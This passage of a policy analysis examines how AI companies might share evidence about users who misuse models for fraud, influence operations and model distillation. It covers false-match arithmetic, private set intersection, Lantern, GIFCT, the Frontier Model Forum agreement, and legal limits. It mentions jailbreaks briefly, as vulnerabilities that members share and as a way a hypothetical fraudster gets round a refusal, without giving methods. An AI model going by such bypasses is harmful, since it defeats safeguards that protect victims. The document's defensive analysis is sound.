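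AI companies have an advantage here over security vendors, who see only the finished e-mail or program. Alder can read what the user typed before the model improved it, including the language they prefer, the mistakes they repeat and the victims they have in mind. This evidence may be quite distinctive, but it consists of private conversations, so it is harder to share than a technique number.

### How rare coincidences add up

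Suppose Alder and Birch each have 10,000 banned accounts, and 50 actors have one account on each list. Software compares every account on one list with every account on the other. It finds all 50 shared actors but also wrongly matches one in every million unrelated pairs. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such comparison:

- 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 pairs;
- 100,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 false matches.

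The software therefore reports about 150 matches, of which 50 are right. It is wrong about only one unrelated pair in a million, but there are so many unrelated pairs that each match is twice as likely to be false as true.

In general, if the lists contain *n* and *m* accounts and the error rate is *p*, the software produces about *nmp* false matches. If it also finds all *T* true matches, the share of correct matches is *T*/(*T* + *nmp*). For 95% of the matches to be correct in this example, the error rate would have to be about one in 38 million.

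Checking a second kind of evidence can remove most false matches. If only one in 1,000 false matches passed the second check, the 100 false matches would fall to 0.1 on average. If 30 of the 50 shared actors had reused that evidence too, the companies would find those 30 and miss the other 20. This works only if the two kinds of evidence are independent. An IP address and a time zone often aren't, because people in the same place tend to share both.

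Asking about a single user doesn't improve the odds by itself. If Alder picks an account from its list at random, there is a 0.5% chance that the actor is also on Birch's list and a 1% chance of a false match, so a match is still twice as likely to be false as true. The odds improve if Alder has a reason to ask. Suppose the user told Alder's model that they were moving to Birch, and Alder's investigators think there is a 50% chance that Birch has banned them too. A match would then be right about 98% of the time.

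The consequences of a false match also depend on whom the companies compare. In the example, Birch has already banned everyone on its list, so a false match joins two unrelated files, much as one doubtful alias joined 114 names to 400. If Birch compared Alder's list with 10 million current customers at the same error rate, it would get about 100,000 false matches, most of them probably with people who had done nothing wrong. Banning anyone on such a match alone would be reckless.

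### Comparing lists without revealing them

Alder and Birch may not want to show each other their lists, and privacy law may not let them. A simple alternative is to compare hashes:

1. The companies agree on a format, such as e-mail addresses in lower case with no spaces.
2. Each company runs its addresses through the same hash function, which turns every address into a code.
3. They exchange the codes.
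4. Each company looks for codes that are on both lists and finds the matching accounts in its own records.

A hash function can't be run in reverse, but if there are few possible inputs, somebody who has the codes can find the inputs by hashing every possibility and seeing which codes match. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) gives the example of Australian surnames. Fewer than 400,000 are in use, and a computer can hash them all in seconds. Birch could do the same with every IP address in the older, still common format, about 4.3 billion in all. E-mail addresses are harder to guess, but Birch could try millions from leaked customer lists.

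Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warn companies in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that a hashed phone number looks meaningless but can still identify a user. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would keep outsiders from guessing the inputs, but Alder and Birch would both need the key, so each could still guess the other's inputs.

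Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the entries that several lists have in common while keeping the rest hidden. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, developed one for institutions that want to find IP addresses in several of their network logs. The simpler of their two versions relies on a separate organisation, the aggregator, to do the comparison. With two companies and small numbers, it works like this:

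1. Alder and Birch agree on a secret key and don't tell the aggregator.
2. Each company uses the key to turn every IP address on its list into a number. Suppose an address on both lists becomes 7.
3. Each company multiplies the number by its own position in the group. Alder is participant 1 and gets 7, and Birch is participant 2 and gets 14.
4. The aggregator treats the results as points on a graph, (1, 7) and (2, 14), and draws a straight line through them. The line passes through zero, so the points came from the same address.
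5. The aggregator tells each company which of its points matched, and the company looks up the address.

If Birch had a different address that became 5, its point would be (2, 10). A line through (1, 7) and (2, 10) crosses the vertical axis at 4 instead of zero, so the aggregator would know that the addresses differed. The real method uses very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so different addresses are very unlikely to produce zero by chance. The participants can also require an address to be on three or more lists. The aggregator then needs that many points and fits a curve instead of a line.

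Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on logs from CANARIE, which provides internet connections to Canadian universities and other institutions. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses from each, the method took 170 seconds, while an earlier one would have needed several days. Computing time therefore shouldn't stop AI companies from comparing lists of banned accounts, which are probably smaller than many network logs.

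The method also assumes that participants follow the rules, even if they are curious about each other's data. If Birch secretly gave the aggregator the key, the aggregator could start guessing Alder's addresses. Birch could also list an address it had never seen, perhaps a journalist's, to find out whether Alder had banned that person. Stricter versions of private set intersection don't prevent this, because they can't verify that an entry is genuine.

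Private matching also doesn't make weak evidence stronger. CANARIE looks for outside addresses that suddenly contact many universities because that behavior is suspicious in itself, but an address that connects to two chatbots may belong to a student who uses both. Private matching hides the accounts that don't match, but it would still return all 100 false matches in the earlier example.

### Lantern

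Two existing programmes show how competing companies handle such evidence. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, launched Lantern in 2023. When a company finds abuse on its platform, it can share a "signal", such as a web address, file hash or username, that may help other companies find related activity.

According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had enrolled by the end of that year, three of them financial institutions. Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025:

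| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |

Only 0.7% of the signals were account information, the kind most likely to show that two companies have the same user. In one case where such signals helped, Meta shared usernames and links from an investigation into a suspected abuser in Brazil. Roblox used them to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned, and Discord also found accounts to ban. Some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had removed earlier, which made both companies more confident in those decisions. In another case, Meta's signals helped the payments company Block identify 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service.

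A company that receives a signal through Lantern has to investigate and find a violation of its own rules before acting. This limits the damage from a false match, although a busy investigator might still give too much weight to another company's suspicion.

Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, compared with 102,082 in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the programme became less effective, because companies report results voluntarily and have changed how they count them. But Tech Coalition also acknowledges that companies are sharing less account information and that some signals are out of date when they arrive. It wants companies to share recent signals, and several about each offender, to give recipients more chances of finding a match.

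Lantern has had little to do with AI companies' own users so far. Social media companies contributed all 5,641 of its AI-related signals in 2025, mostly links to apps that create fake nude images. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned a group for companies that offer AI services.

### GIFCT's hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database that identifies content instead of people. A member company that finds a terrorist video can add its hash to the database if the video meets agreed criteria. When somebody uploads the same video to another member's platform, that member's software detects the match. The second company then reviews the video and applies its own rules. Members don't share any user data this way.

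GIFCT explains that its database uses cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which also match images or videos that look similar. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item. One attack in Udaipur, India, accounts for almost 120,000 hashes, which suggests that many versions of one event's footage can circulate.

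AI companies could share hashes of the malware that users upload in much the same way. If Alder had added the hash of the broken password stealer to a shared database, Birch could have found the new account on the day the user uploaded the program. But a match would show only that both companies had seen the same file. Hashes would be less useful for text that a model writes, because the model can word a phishing e-mail slightly differently each time. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but isn't on the organisation's list of members that use the hash database or are connecting to it.

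The database's accuracy is hard to judge. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes by the end of 2025. Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the original decision, but members chose which hashes to comment on, so their feedback may not represent the other 98%.

Critics worry about both programmes. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion among companies, civil society groups and other members. Participants warned that sharing usernames makes it easier to suspect the wrong person, and that a system built for one kind of harm can gradually spread to others. Small companies may lack the staff to check what they receive, and users often can't find out why they lost an account. One participant thought not sharing at all would probably do more harm, especially to children.

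BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, recommended regular quality checks on signals and suggested exploring outside audits and access for researchers. Audits would help because the headline figures for Lantern and GIFCT's database omit the number of wrong matches. Without that number, an AI company can't use either programme to estimate its own share of false matches.

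### When the account doesn't reveal its user

Even a correct match between two accounts can lead to the wrong person. Suppose the payroll fraudster buys a stolen login to a nurse's account at Birch. The e-mail address and payment card belong to the nurse, who may also have an account at Alder. If Birch shares those details, Alder will find the nurse. Birch would have to work out when the login was stolen and share only evidence from after that date, such as the fraudster's files or IP addresses.

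Resellers cause the opposite problem, because one set of account details can hide many users. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accused of copying Claude went through services that resell access to AI models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. If Alder and Birch both found that service's payment card, they would have identified the same reseller but might be investigating different customers. Prompts could help separate the customers, but the service may also spread one customer's prompts over hundreds of accounts.

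Sometimes companies have no account to compare because the actor is using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that developers can't monitor how people use such a model after downloading it, or take it back. Zhang cites an estimate that the best open-weight models are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones, so actors who want strong tools can use them too.

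If the fraudster ran such a model at home, neither Alder nor Birch would see anything, and investigators would have to start from the e-mails that victims received. The fraudster could also plan the whole operation privately and ask Birch's model only to polish a message about a change to the payroll system, which would look to Birch like ordinary office work.

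## Through which channels AI companies share, and what holds them back

Suppose Alder has good evidence about the payroll fraudster and wants to share it with Birch. Alder's investigators could e-mail someone they know at Birch, but that contact may change jobs, Alder's lawyers may object, and a third company that needs the same warning won't get it. A sharing channel is an arrangement, with members and rules, through which organisations exchange threat information. It can deal with these problems in advance. AI companies have one working channel of their own, and governments and industry groups have proposed several more.

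### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum explains that it had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried briefing members on lessons from each other's publications, including OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) that Anthropic had described.

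Members can share information in three categories:

- vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works;
- threats, which are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of possible threat actors and indicators;
- capabilities of concern, which are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

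The agreement also limits what the recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents, and conducting safety research. A company that learned of a jailbreak for a competitor's model could therefore check whether its own model had the same flaw, but it couldn't use the jailbreak in a sales pitch.

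In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as biology questions that could come from either a student or a terrorist. In May, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

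Neither account gives the number of items the companies shared, describes a specific improvement or mentions a case in which two companies found the same user. Lantern, the child-safety programme, publishes yearly counts for each type of signal. The Forum could do the same without revealing anything sensitive. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has helped anyone recognise a misuse actor.

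### Would the agreement cover a fraudster?

The agreement's definition of "threats" concerns attacks on models. The payroll fraudster opened an ordinary account at Alder and asked for help with some e-mails and a program. This fraudster is a threat to payroll departments, but didn't break into Alder's model or steal it.

The answer might change if Alder's model had refused to help and the user had got round the refusal with a jailbreak. Alder could share the jailbreak as a vulnerability and could probably describe the user as someone who had manipulated a model. Oddly, the agreement would then cover a fraudster who had to trick the model, but perhaps not one whose requests the model simply answered.

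Alder could also argue that a banned user who comes back with a new account has gained unauthorised access. That argument doesn't help Birch, which had never banned this person when they opened their account there.

The third category isn't much use either, because it covers what models can do and how much harm that could cause. A state hacking group such as GTG-1002 fits it reasonably well, but an ordinary payroll fraud doesn't. "Threat actor profiling" is one of the permitted uses, but only for information that already falls into one of the three categories.

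The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the teams working on the most serious risks get information they can use. This is sensible, because a warning about a biological weapon could get lost if six large companies sent each other every account they banned for fraud. But the narrow scope leaves scams and influence operations, which appear often in AI companies' public reports, without an obvious channel. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign concerned political posts, which don't fit any of the three categories well, so companies evidently do share such information when they want to.

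The agreement also covers only six companies, so a user banned by all of them could still go to a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. In February, the Forum was planning to test sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

### Sharing about copied models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun to use the Forum against illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can copy much of what the other model does. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that distilled their models in breach of their terms of service.

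Distillation fits the agreement better than payroll fraud does. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had used fraudulent accounts, which is easy to describe as unauthorised access. The evidence against them, such as shared payment methods, was much the same as an investigator would need against people who misuse AI in other ways. If the Forum's members can compare such evidence for distillation, they have already solved some of the practical problems of comparing it for fraud.

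But distillation is unusual because the AI company is the victim. OpenAI loses some of its lead if a competitor copies its model, so it has a direct commercial reason to give and receive warnings. When a fraudster empties a payroll account, the employer and its staff bear the loss. Companies that cooperate readily on distillation may therefore be much less willing to spend money on warnings about fraud.

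### Other planned channels

Four other channels were at different stages in 2026:

| Channel | What it would carry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Threats and incidents involving AI, shared between companies and the US government | Still a draft memo in February 2026, with no sign of a launch by early December |
| US coordination group | Software flaws that AI models discover | Announced by the White House in July 2026 |
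| SAFE | Confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses | A draft open for proposals in August 2026 |
| Paris Call | Alerts about serious AI incidents | Signed in November 2026, without deadlines |

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, lets organisations in one industry, such as banking or water supply, exchange warnings. The White House called for an AI-ISAC in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in February 2026 that a draft memo was still circulating within government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were anxious not to duplicate what private companies already had.

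CISA's position has become less certain since then. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes how the coordination group would let AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws that AI models find, partly to avoid working on the same ones. A hospital could use the group to learn what to patch, but Birch couldn't use it to ask about a customer.

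SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chip company Nvidia. SAFE's draft principles include confidential reporting, prompt notice to anyone affected and independent governance that no single vendor controls, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that such a channel is necessary because an AI agent's bad behaviour often has no patch and no vulnerability number. The same is true of a misuse actor, but SAFE is mainly about AI systems that fail, so it would suit the break-in at Hugging Face much better than Alder's case.

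Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. A payroll fraud would hardly count as a serious incident, and the promise would not cover Google's Gemini or Meta's models.

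### The case for a fusion centre

Some analysts want the US government to work more closely with AI companies than a mailing list allows. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a fusion centre, where analysts from the government and the leading AI companies would work together and combine what they know.

Hersman's main example is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In Hersman's view, the two sides had no shared facts or standard process, so they improvised the rules.

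The argument is strongest for biological weapons. AI companies can see what users ask, but information about which governments or groups are trying to build such weapons is mostly classified. A strange series of questions about a virus might mean little to a company but a great deal to an intelligence agency that already knew of the person asking. Hersman points out that cybersecurity has established ways to share at least unclassified information, but biology has no comparable arrangement between AI companies and government.

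Other experts also give this kind of work a high priority. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. They ranked information and incident sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness and second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems.

After the attacks of September 2001, US states and cities set up dozens of fusion centres to share information about terrorism. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2012 that the intelligence these centres sent to the federal government was of uneven quality, often late and sometimes a danger to civil liberties. An AI fusion centre would have fewer members and a narrower subject, which might help, but bringing analysts together wouldn't guarantee that they had useful information to share. AI companies may also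 hesitate to share information with a government that recently ordered one of them to withdraw its best models.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is one reason companies might avoid talking to each other at all. It protects competition, and companies that exchange information about prices, product plans or customers may find it easier to stop competing. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

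Felstead thinks that most cooperation on safety would pass this test. But a company can't be sure in advance, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. The government, private companies and individuals can all sue. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what AI companies may do together.

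Security companies once had the same worry. In 2014, the two agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The statement showed companies how the agencies would look at the question, though a statement like this doesn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits.

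The same reasoning works well for a file hash or a jailbreak but less well for a list of banned customers, because Felstead warns competitors against exchanging customer data. The risk grows if the companies also agree to refuse service to everyone on the list, since courts may treat a joint refusal to deal as a boycott. Alder and Birch would be safer if each looked at the evidence and decided for itself whom to refuse.

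Companies need to be particularly careful when they share information about distillation. DeepSeek sells AI models, so American companies that help each other keep it out are also acting together against a competitor. They have a good defense, since they are enforcing their own terms against fraudulent accounts, but it would be weaker if they began to share information about competitors that had broken no rules.

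### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", but separate from the agency CISA) gives companies firmer protection. It lets them share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even if another law would forbid it. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and protects companies from lawsuits over it.

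Whether these protections cover a misuse case depends on what the company wants to share. Under the Act, an indicator is information needed to describe or identify a cybersecurity threat or certain related things, such as a security flaw or a way of defeating a security control. A cybersecurity threat has to involve an unauthorised attempt to harm a computer system or the information in it. An action that does nothing more than break a consumer service's terms isn't enough. On a plain reading, this gives different answers for different parts of a misuse file:

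| Information | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The broken password stealer and its hash | Very probably | The program attacks other people's computers |
| An e-mail that tricks staff into revealing a password | Very probably | The Act includes ways of tricking legitimate users into weakening security |
| An e-mail that only asks for a salary to go to a new bank account | Unclear | It is fraud, but it may not attack a computer system |
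| The user's e-mail address | Sometimes | The company must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat |
| Prompts for fake political posts | Probably not | Nobody is attacking a computer system |
| Accounts used for distillation | Unclear | They may only break the terms of service, though fraudulent access could change the answer |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, takes a similar view of the Act. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for things like distillation attacks.

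Felstead prefers a separate exemption modelled on the 2015 Act. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would protect companies that exchange information to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The draft would suit the Forum's agreement, but it would help Alder only if Congress defined "frontier model risk" broadly enough to include ordinary crimes that people commit with a model's help.

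For now, Congress can't agree on how to keep the existing law. The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with several gaps. According to Roll Call, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it bans the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted the protections extended through 2035.

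The Act's latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported on 8 December that a new House bill to fund the government until 19 March would extend the Act again. Paul will lose the committee chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

The gaps provide some evidence of how much the protections matter. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term law, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Companies that already had sharing habits and contracts apparently carried on. AI companies have far less experience of exchanging data about their users, so they are probably more like the organisations that may have been discouraged.

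### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, which often includes an e-mail or IP address. Alder would need a legal basis for sending such information to Birch. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", for which the regulation's introduction gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. Alder would still have to show that the sharing was necessary, send no more than Birch needed, and weigh its reasons against the user's interests.

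A list of suspected criminals is harder to justify. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of personal data about criminal convictions and offences, and a private company generally needs specific permission in EU or national law to keep such data. The restriction could apply to a file that describes a named user as a fraudster, although it is less clear how far it covers suspicions.

People also usually have the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. A company that receives their data from someone else normally has to tell them, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Birch would therefore take a considerable legal risk if it automatically banned anyone Alder had banned.

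Companies can still share information. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, encourages organisations to exchange cybersecurity information, including information about threat actors, though the GDPR still applies. Alder could send Birch the hash of the password stealer with little difficulty, but it would need a stronger and better-documented reason to send the user's name.

### Why a company might still keep quiet

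A company that is allowed to share its findings may still see no advantage in doing so. Investigations cost money, and competitors can use shared findings without employing investigators of their own. The usual remedy for this free riding is to require members of a sharing group to contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance does this, and its members are direct competitors, so companies will evidently accept such a rule. But a quota can encourage the wrong kind of sharing, because sending thousands of old IP addresses is easier than carefully documenting one case.

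Alder may also worry about what its findings reveal to a competitor. A set of prompts can show how Alder detects misuse, which safeguards failed and what its customers use the model for. The Forum tries to deal with this by restricting how members may use what they receive. Antivirus companies accepted a similar risk when they sent each other malware samples under MITRE's numbering project. That project failed, but fear of competitors doesn't seem to have been the main reason. A malware sample, though, usually reveals more about the attacker than about the company that found it, while a conversation with Claude or ChatGPT also reveals how the model responded.

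Fear of bad publicity is a more complicated motive. The company that reports the most misuse can look as if it has the most dangerous product, even if it is just the best at finding misuse. But Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse voluntarily, so they must expect some benefit from looking vigilant, and they choose which cases to publish. Confidential reporting makes it easier to admit an embarrassing failure, and aviation has used it for decades. Pilots and other staff in the United States can report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes identifying details before it releases the reports. SAFE's draft principles borrow the idea of confidentiality, but a large AI company would be harder to disguise than a pilot, because only a few companies have models as capable as Claude or Gemini.

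Alder might also be sued, either by a user it wrongly called a fraudster or by a victim who learned that it had known about the fraud for weeks. The 2015 Act reduces the first risk for information that counts as an indicator. Congress could extend the same protection to other kinds of misuse, but the law would then protect careless accusations too unless it set conditions. It would be reasonable to require, for example, that companies keep a record of the evidence and correct mistakes.

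Customers' expectations also limit sharing. A law firm that uses a chatbot for confidential work won't want the provider to share its conversations with other companies in the industry, even with good intentions. Alder could reassure the firm by sharing only small pieces of information, explaining in its terms when it does so, and using private matching. But Lantern's members still rarely share account information, which suggests that such precautions help only up to a point.

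Finally, companies fear that sharing will create a duty to report. If Birch tells Alder that one of Alder's users has caused serious harm, Alder may have to notify a regulator about an incident it would otherwise not have known about. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. It wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and thinks near misses usually belong in voluntary channels.

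The Forum has an interest in this conclusion because it speaks for companies that would have to write the reports. But the problem it describes is real, and other laws have tried to solve it. The 2015 Act bars governments from using the indicators they receive under it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. US aviation regulators generally don't fine pilots for accidental violations if the pilots reported them to NASA within ten days. Both give some protection to those who share information but keep the underlying rules in place. An AI law could likewise promise not to punish a company for what it shares, while still requiring it to report a death. Without that requirement, a company could tell its competitors about a disaster and claim that regulators had no right to ask about it.

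On 12 November 2026, the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Members also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force had not adopted any rule or new legal protection.

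### The objection to shared ban lists

The simplest thing AI companies could share is a list of people they have banned. Civil-liberties advocates have good reasons to oppose this. Someone Alder bans by mistake can normally use Birch instead, but with a shared list, one mistake could shut them out of every major AI service, and they might never learn why. As more people depend on AI for work and study, such a ban would become a serious penalty, and private companies would impose it without a trial or an independent appeal.

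Some people are especially likely to end up on the list by mistake. A security researcher who tests jailbreaks can look like an attacker, and a journalist who investigates extremists may ask a model the same questions as an extremist. Dissidents often hide their identity and location, as criminals do. The list could also expand beyond its original purpose, as critics of Lantern have warned. A list that began with password thieves could later include people whose political posts a company disliked.

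Governments could make this worse. An official who has no power to silence somebody could quietly suggest that a company add them to the list, and the other companies would then act on the listing. Paul's amendment to the 2015 Act targets this kind of pressure, though it concerns social media. Even if Paul is wrong to hold up the whole law, a sharing channel needs rules about requests from governments.

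Supporters of sharing reply that doing nothing also hurts people. The fraudster's next victims have rights too, and they have no say in whether Alder warns Birch. AI companies already ban users without a trial, and sharing would let them base those bans on better evidence from several companies instead of one. Sharing can also help an innocent user if it shows that somebody else was using their stolen account.

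This is a good argument for sharing evidence, but not for sharing bans. If Alder sends Birch the password stealer and explains where it came from, Birch can check whether its own user has uploaded the same program. If Alder sends only a name and the word "banned", Birch has to trust Alder or ignore the warning. AI companies could adopt Lantern's requirement that each member find a violation of its own rules before acting.

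Banks and other companies in Britain go further and share the names of suspected fraudsters through a national database run by Cifas, a non-profit. Members need evidence strong enough to take to the police before they add somebody, and they aren't supposed to reject an applicant because of a record alone. People can ask to see their records and challenge them. The system has lasted for decades, but members still make mistakes. Britain's financial ombudsman has ordered banks to remove records they couldn't justify, but AI companies have no equivalent ombudsman.

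They would also need a way to withdraw a warning. If Alder discovers three months later that it blamed the wrong person, it has to reach every company that received the accusation, and each of them has to find the right file. That is almost impossible if the warning was an e-mail to a friend at Birch, with no case number and no record of who else got it.

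## A shared record for misuse actors, worked through an example

A shared record could give each of Alder's warnings a case number and a list of recipients. It could also let companies refer to the same misuse actor without agreeing on a name. No AI company seems to use such a record yet, so the design in this section is a proposal. It borrows from published formats for recording attacks on AI systems.

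### Published formats for AI threats

The closest thing to a shared record for misuse actors is MITRE's website for sharing AI incidents, which opened in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says the website's records are based on STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. It lists the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected as useful details to share. Trusted contributors receive anonymised reports from one another. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE required only a few fields to make the form easier to submit.

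That was probably wise. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that nearly all records in the AI Incident Database had basic details such as a date and a deployer, but editors filled in the optional classifications, including one for the attacker's intent, much less consistently. A tidy format also doesn't guarantee contributions. AVID, a catalogue of flaws in AI systems with its own numbering, listed only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports when Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed it.

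dogesec, a threat intelligence company, has published a way to describe prompts in STIX. One record contains the text of the prompt, and a second contains the analyst's judgement about it, with a confidence value. Analysts can therefore change their minds without altering the evidence. But the example searches for an exact sentence, so an attacker could avoid a match by changing one word. The threat-sharing project MISP also has a template for chat prompts.

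Other projects focus on protecting models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* describes step-by-step instructions for responding to attacks such as poisoned training data. MITRE now updates ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, every month, and a recent project added more than 45 techniques (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026). None of this would help Birch recognise a customer who uses a working model for fraud. Nobody seems to have published a STIX extension for misuse actors.

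Gekker and colleagues recommend extending STIX and ATT&CK instead of building parallel systems. The proposal follows that advice and uses STIX's existing record types, with a few extra fields. OASIS, the body that maintains STIX, requires organisations to define such fields formally. Like dogesec's format, the proposal separates evidence from judgement. Dogesec's format also includes the text of prompts, which the proposal leaves out because prompts may contain victims' data.

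### Three records

A company usually knows what its users did before it knows whom they harmed, and it may never learn who they are. The proposal therefore has a separate record for each:

| Record | What it states | Required fields | Who may issue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | These accounts or traces seem to belong together | Issuer, dates of activity, reason for grouping, kinds of evidence held, status | The company that saw the activity |
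| Incident | This event harmed or nearly harmed someone | Issuer, date, summary, AI system, outcome, source, related cluster | Any member, or a public incident database that joins |
| Actor hypothesis | One actor is behind these clusters | Author, date, clusters, meaning of "actor", reasons, confidence | Any member or government that has examined evidence from every cluster listed |

In STIX, these would be "intrusion-set", "incident" and "threat-actor" records. Issuers can write "unknown" in any field except the issuer, author or date of the record. A company could therefore file a cluster on the day it bans an account, rather than wait for a full investigation while the user signs up elsewhere.

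"Kinds of evidence held" might read "payment details, files, IP addresses". Birch would then know what it could ask Alder to compare, without learning anything about the user.

Anyone who publishes an actor hypothesis has to specify whether "actor" means a person, a team or an organisation. Two companies can publish competing hypotheses about the same clusters. Names, countries and motives are optional, but each one needs a source. For example, Anthropic could add GTG-50014 to a record as its own label without asking other companies to adopt it.

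The identifier consists of two letters for the type of record and eight random characters, as in CL-7Q4M2XKD. It doesn't include a country, motive or company, and it isn't a serial number. Each company's software can generate identifiers without waiting for a central office. With 32 possible characters in each position, there are about 1.1 trillion possible identifiers per record type. With 100,000 records, the chance that any two would share an identifier is only about 0.5%, and the operator's server could reject the duplicate.

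### Four links

Companies connect clusters with one of four links:

- **Same as:** the same person or team is behind both clusters.
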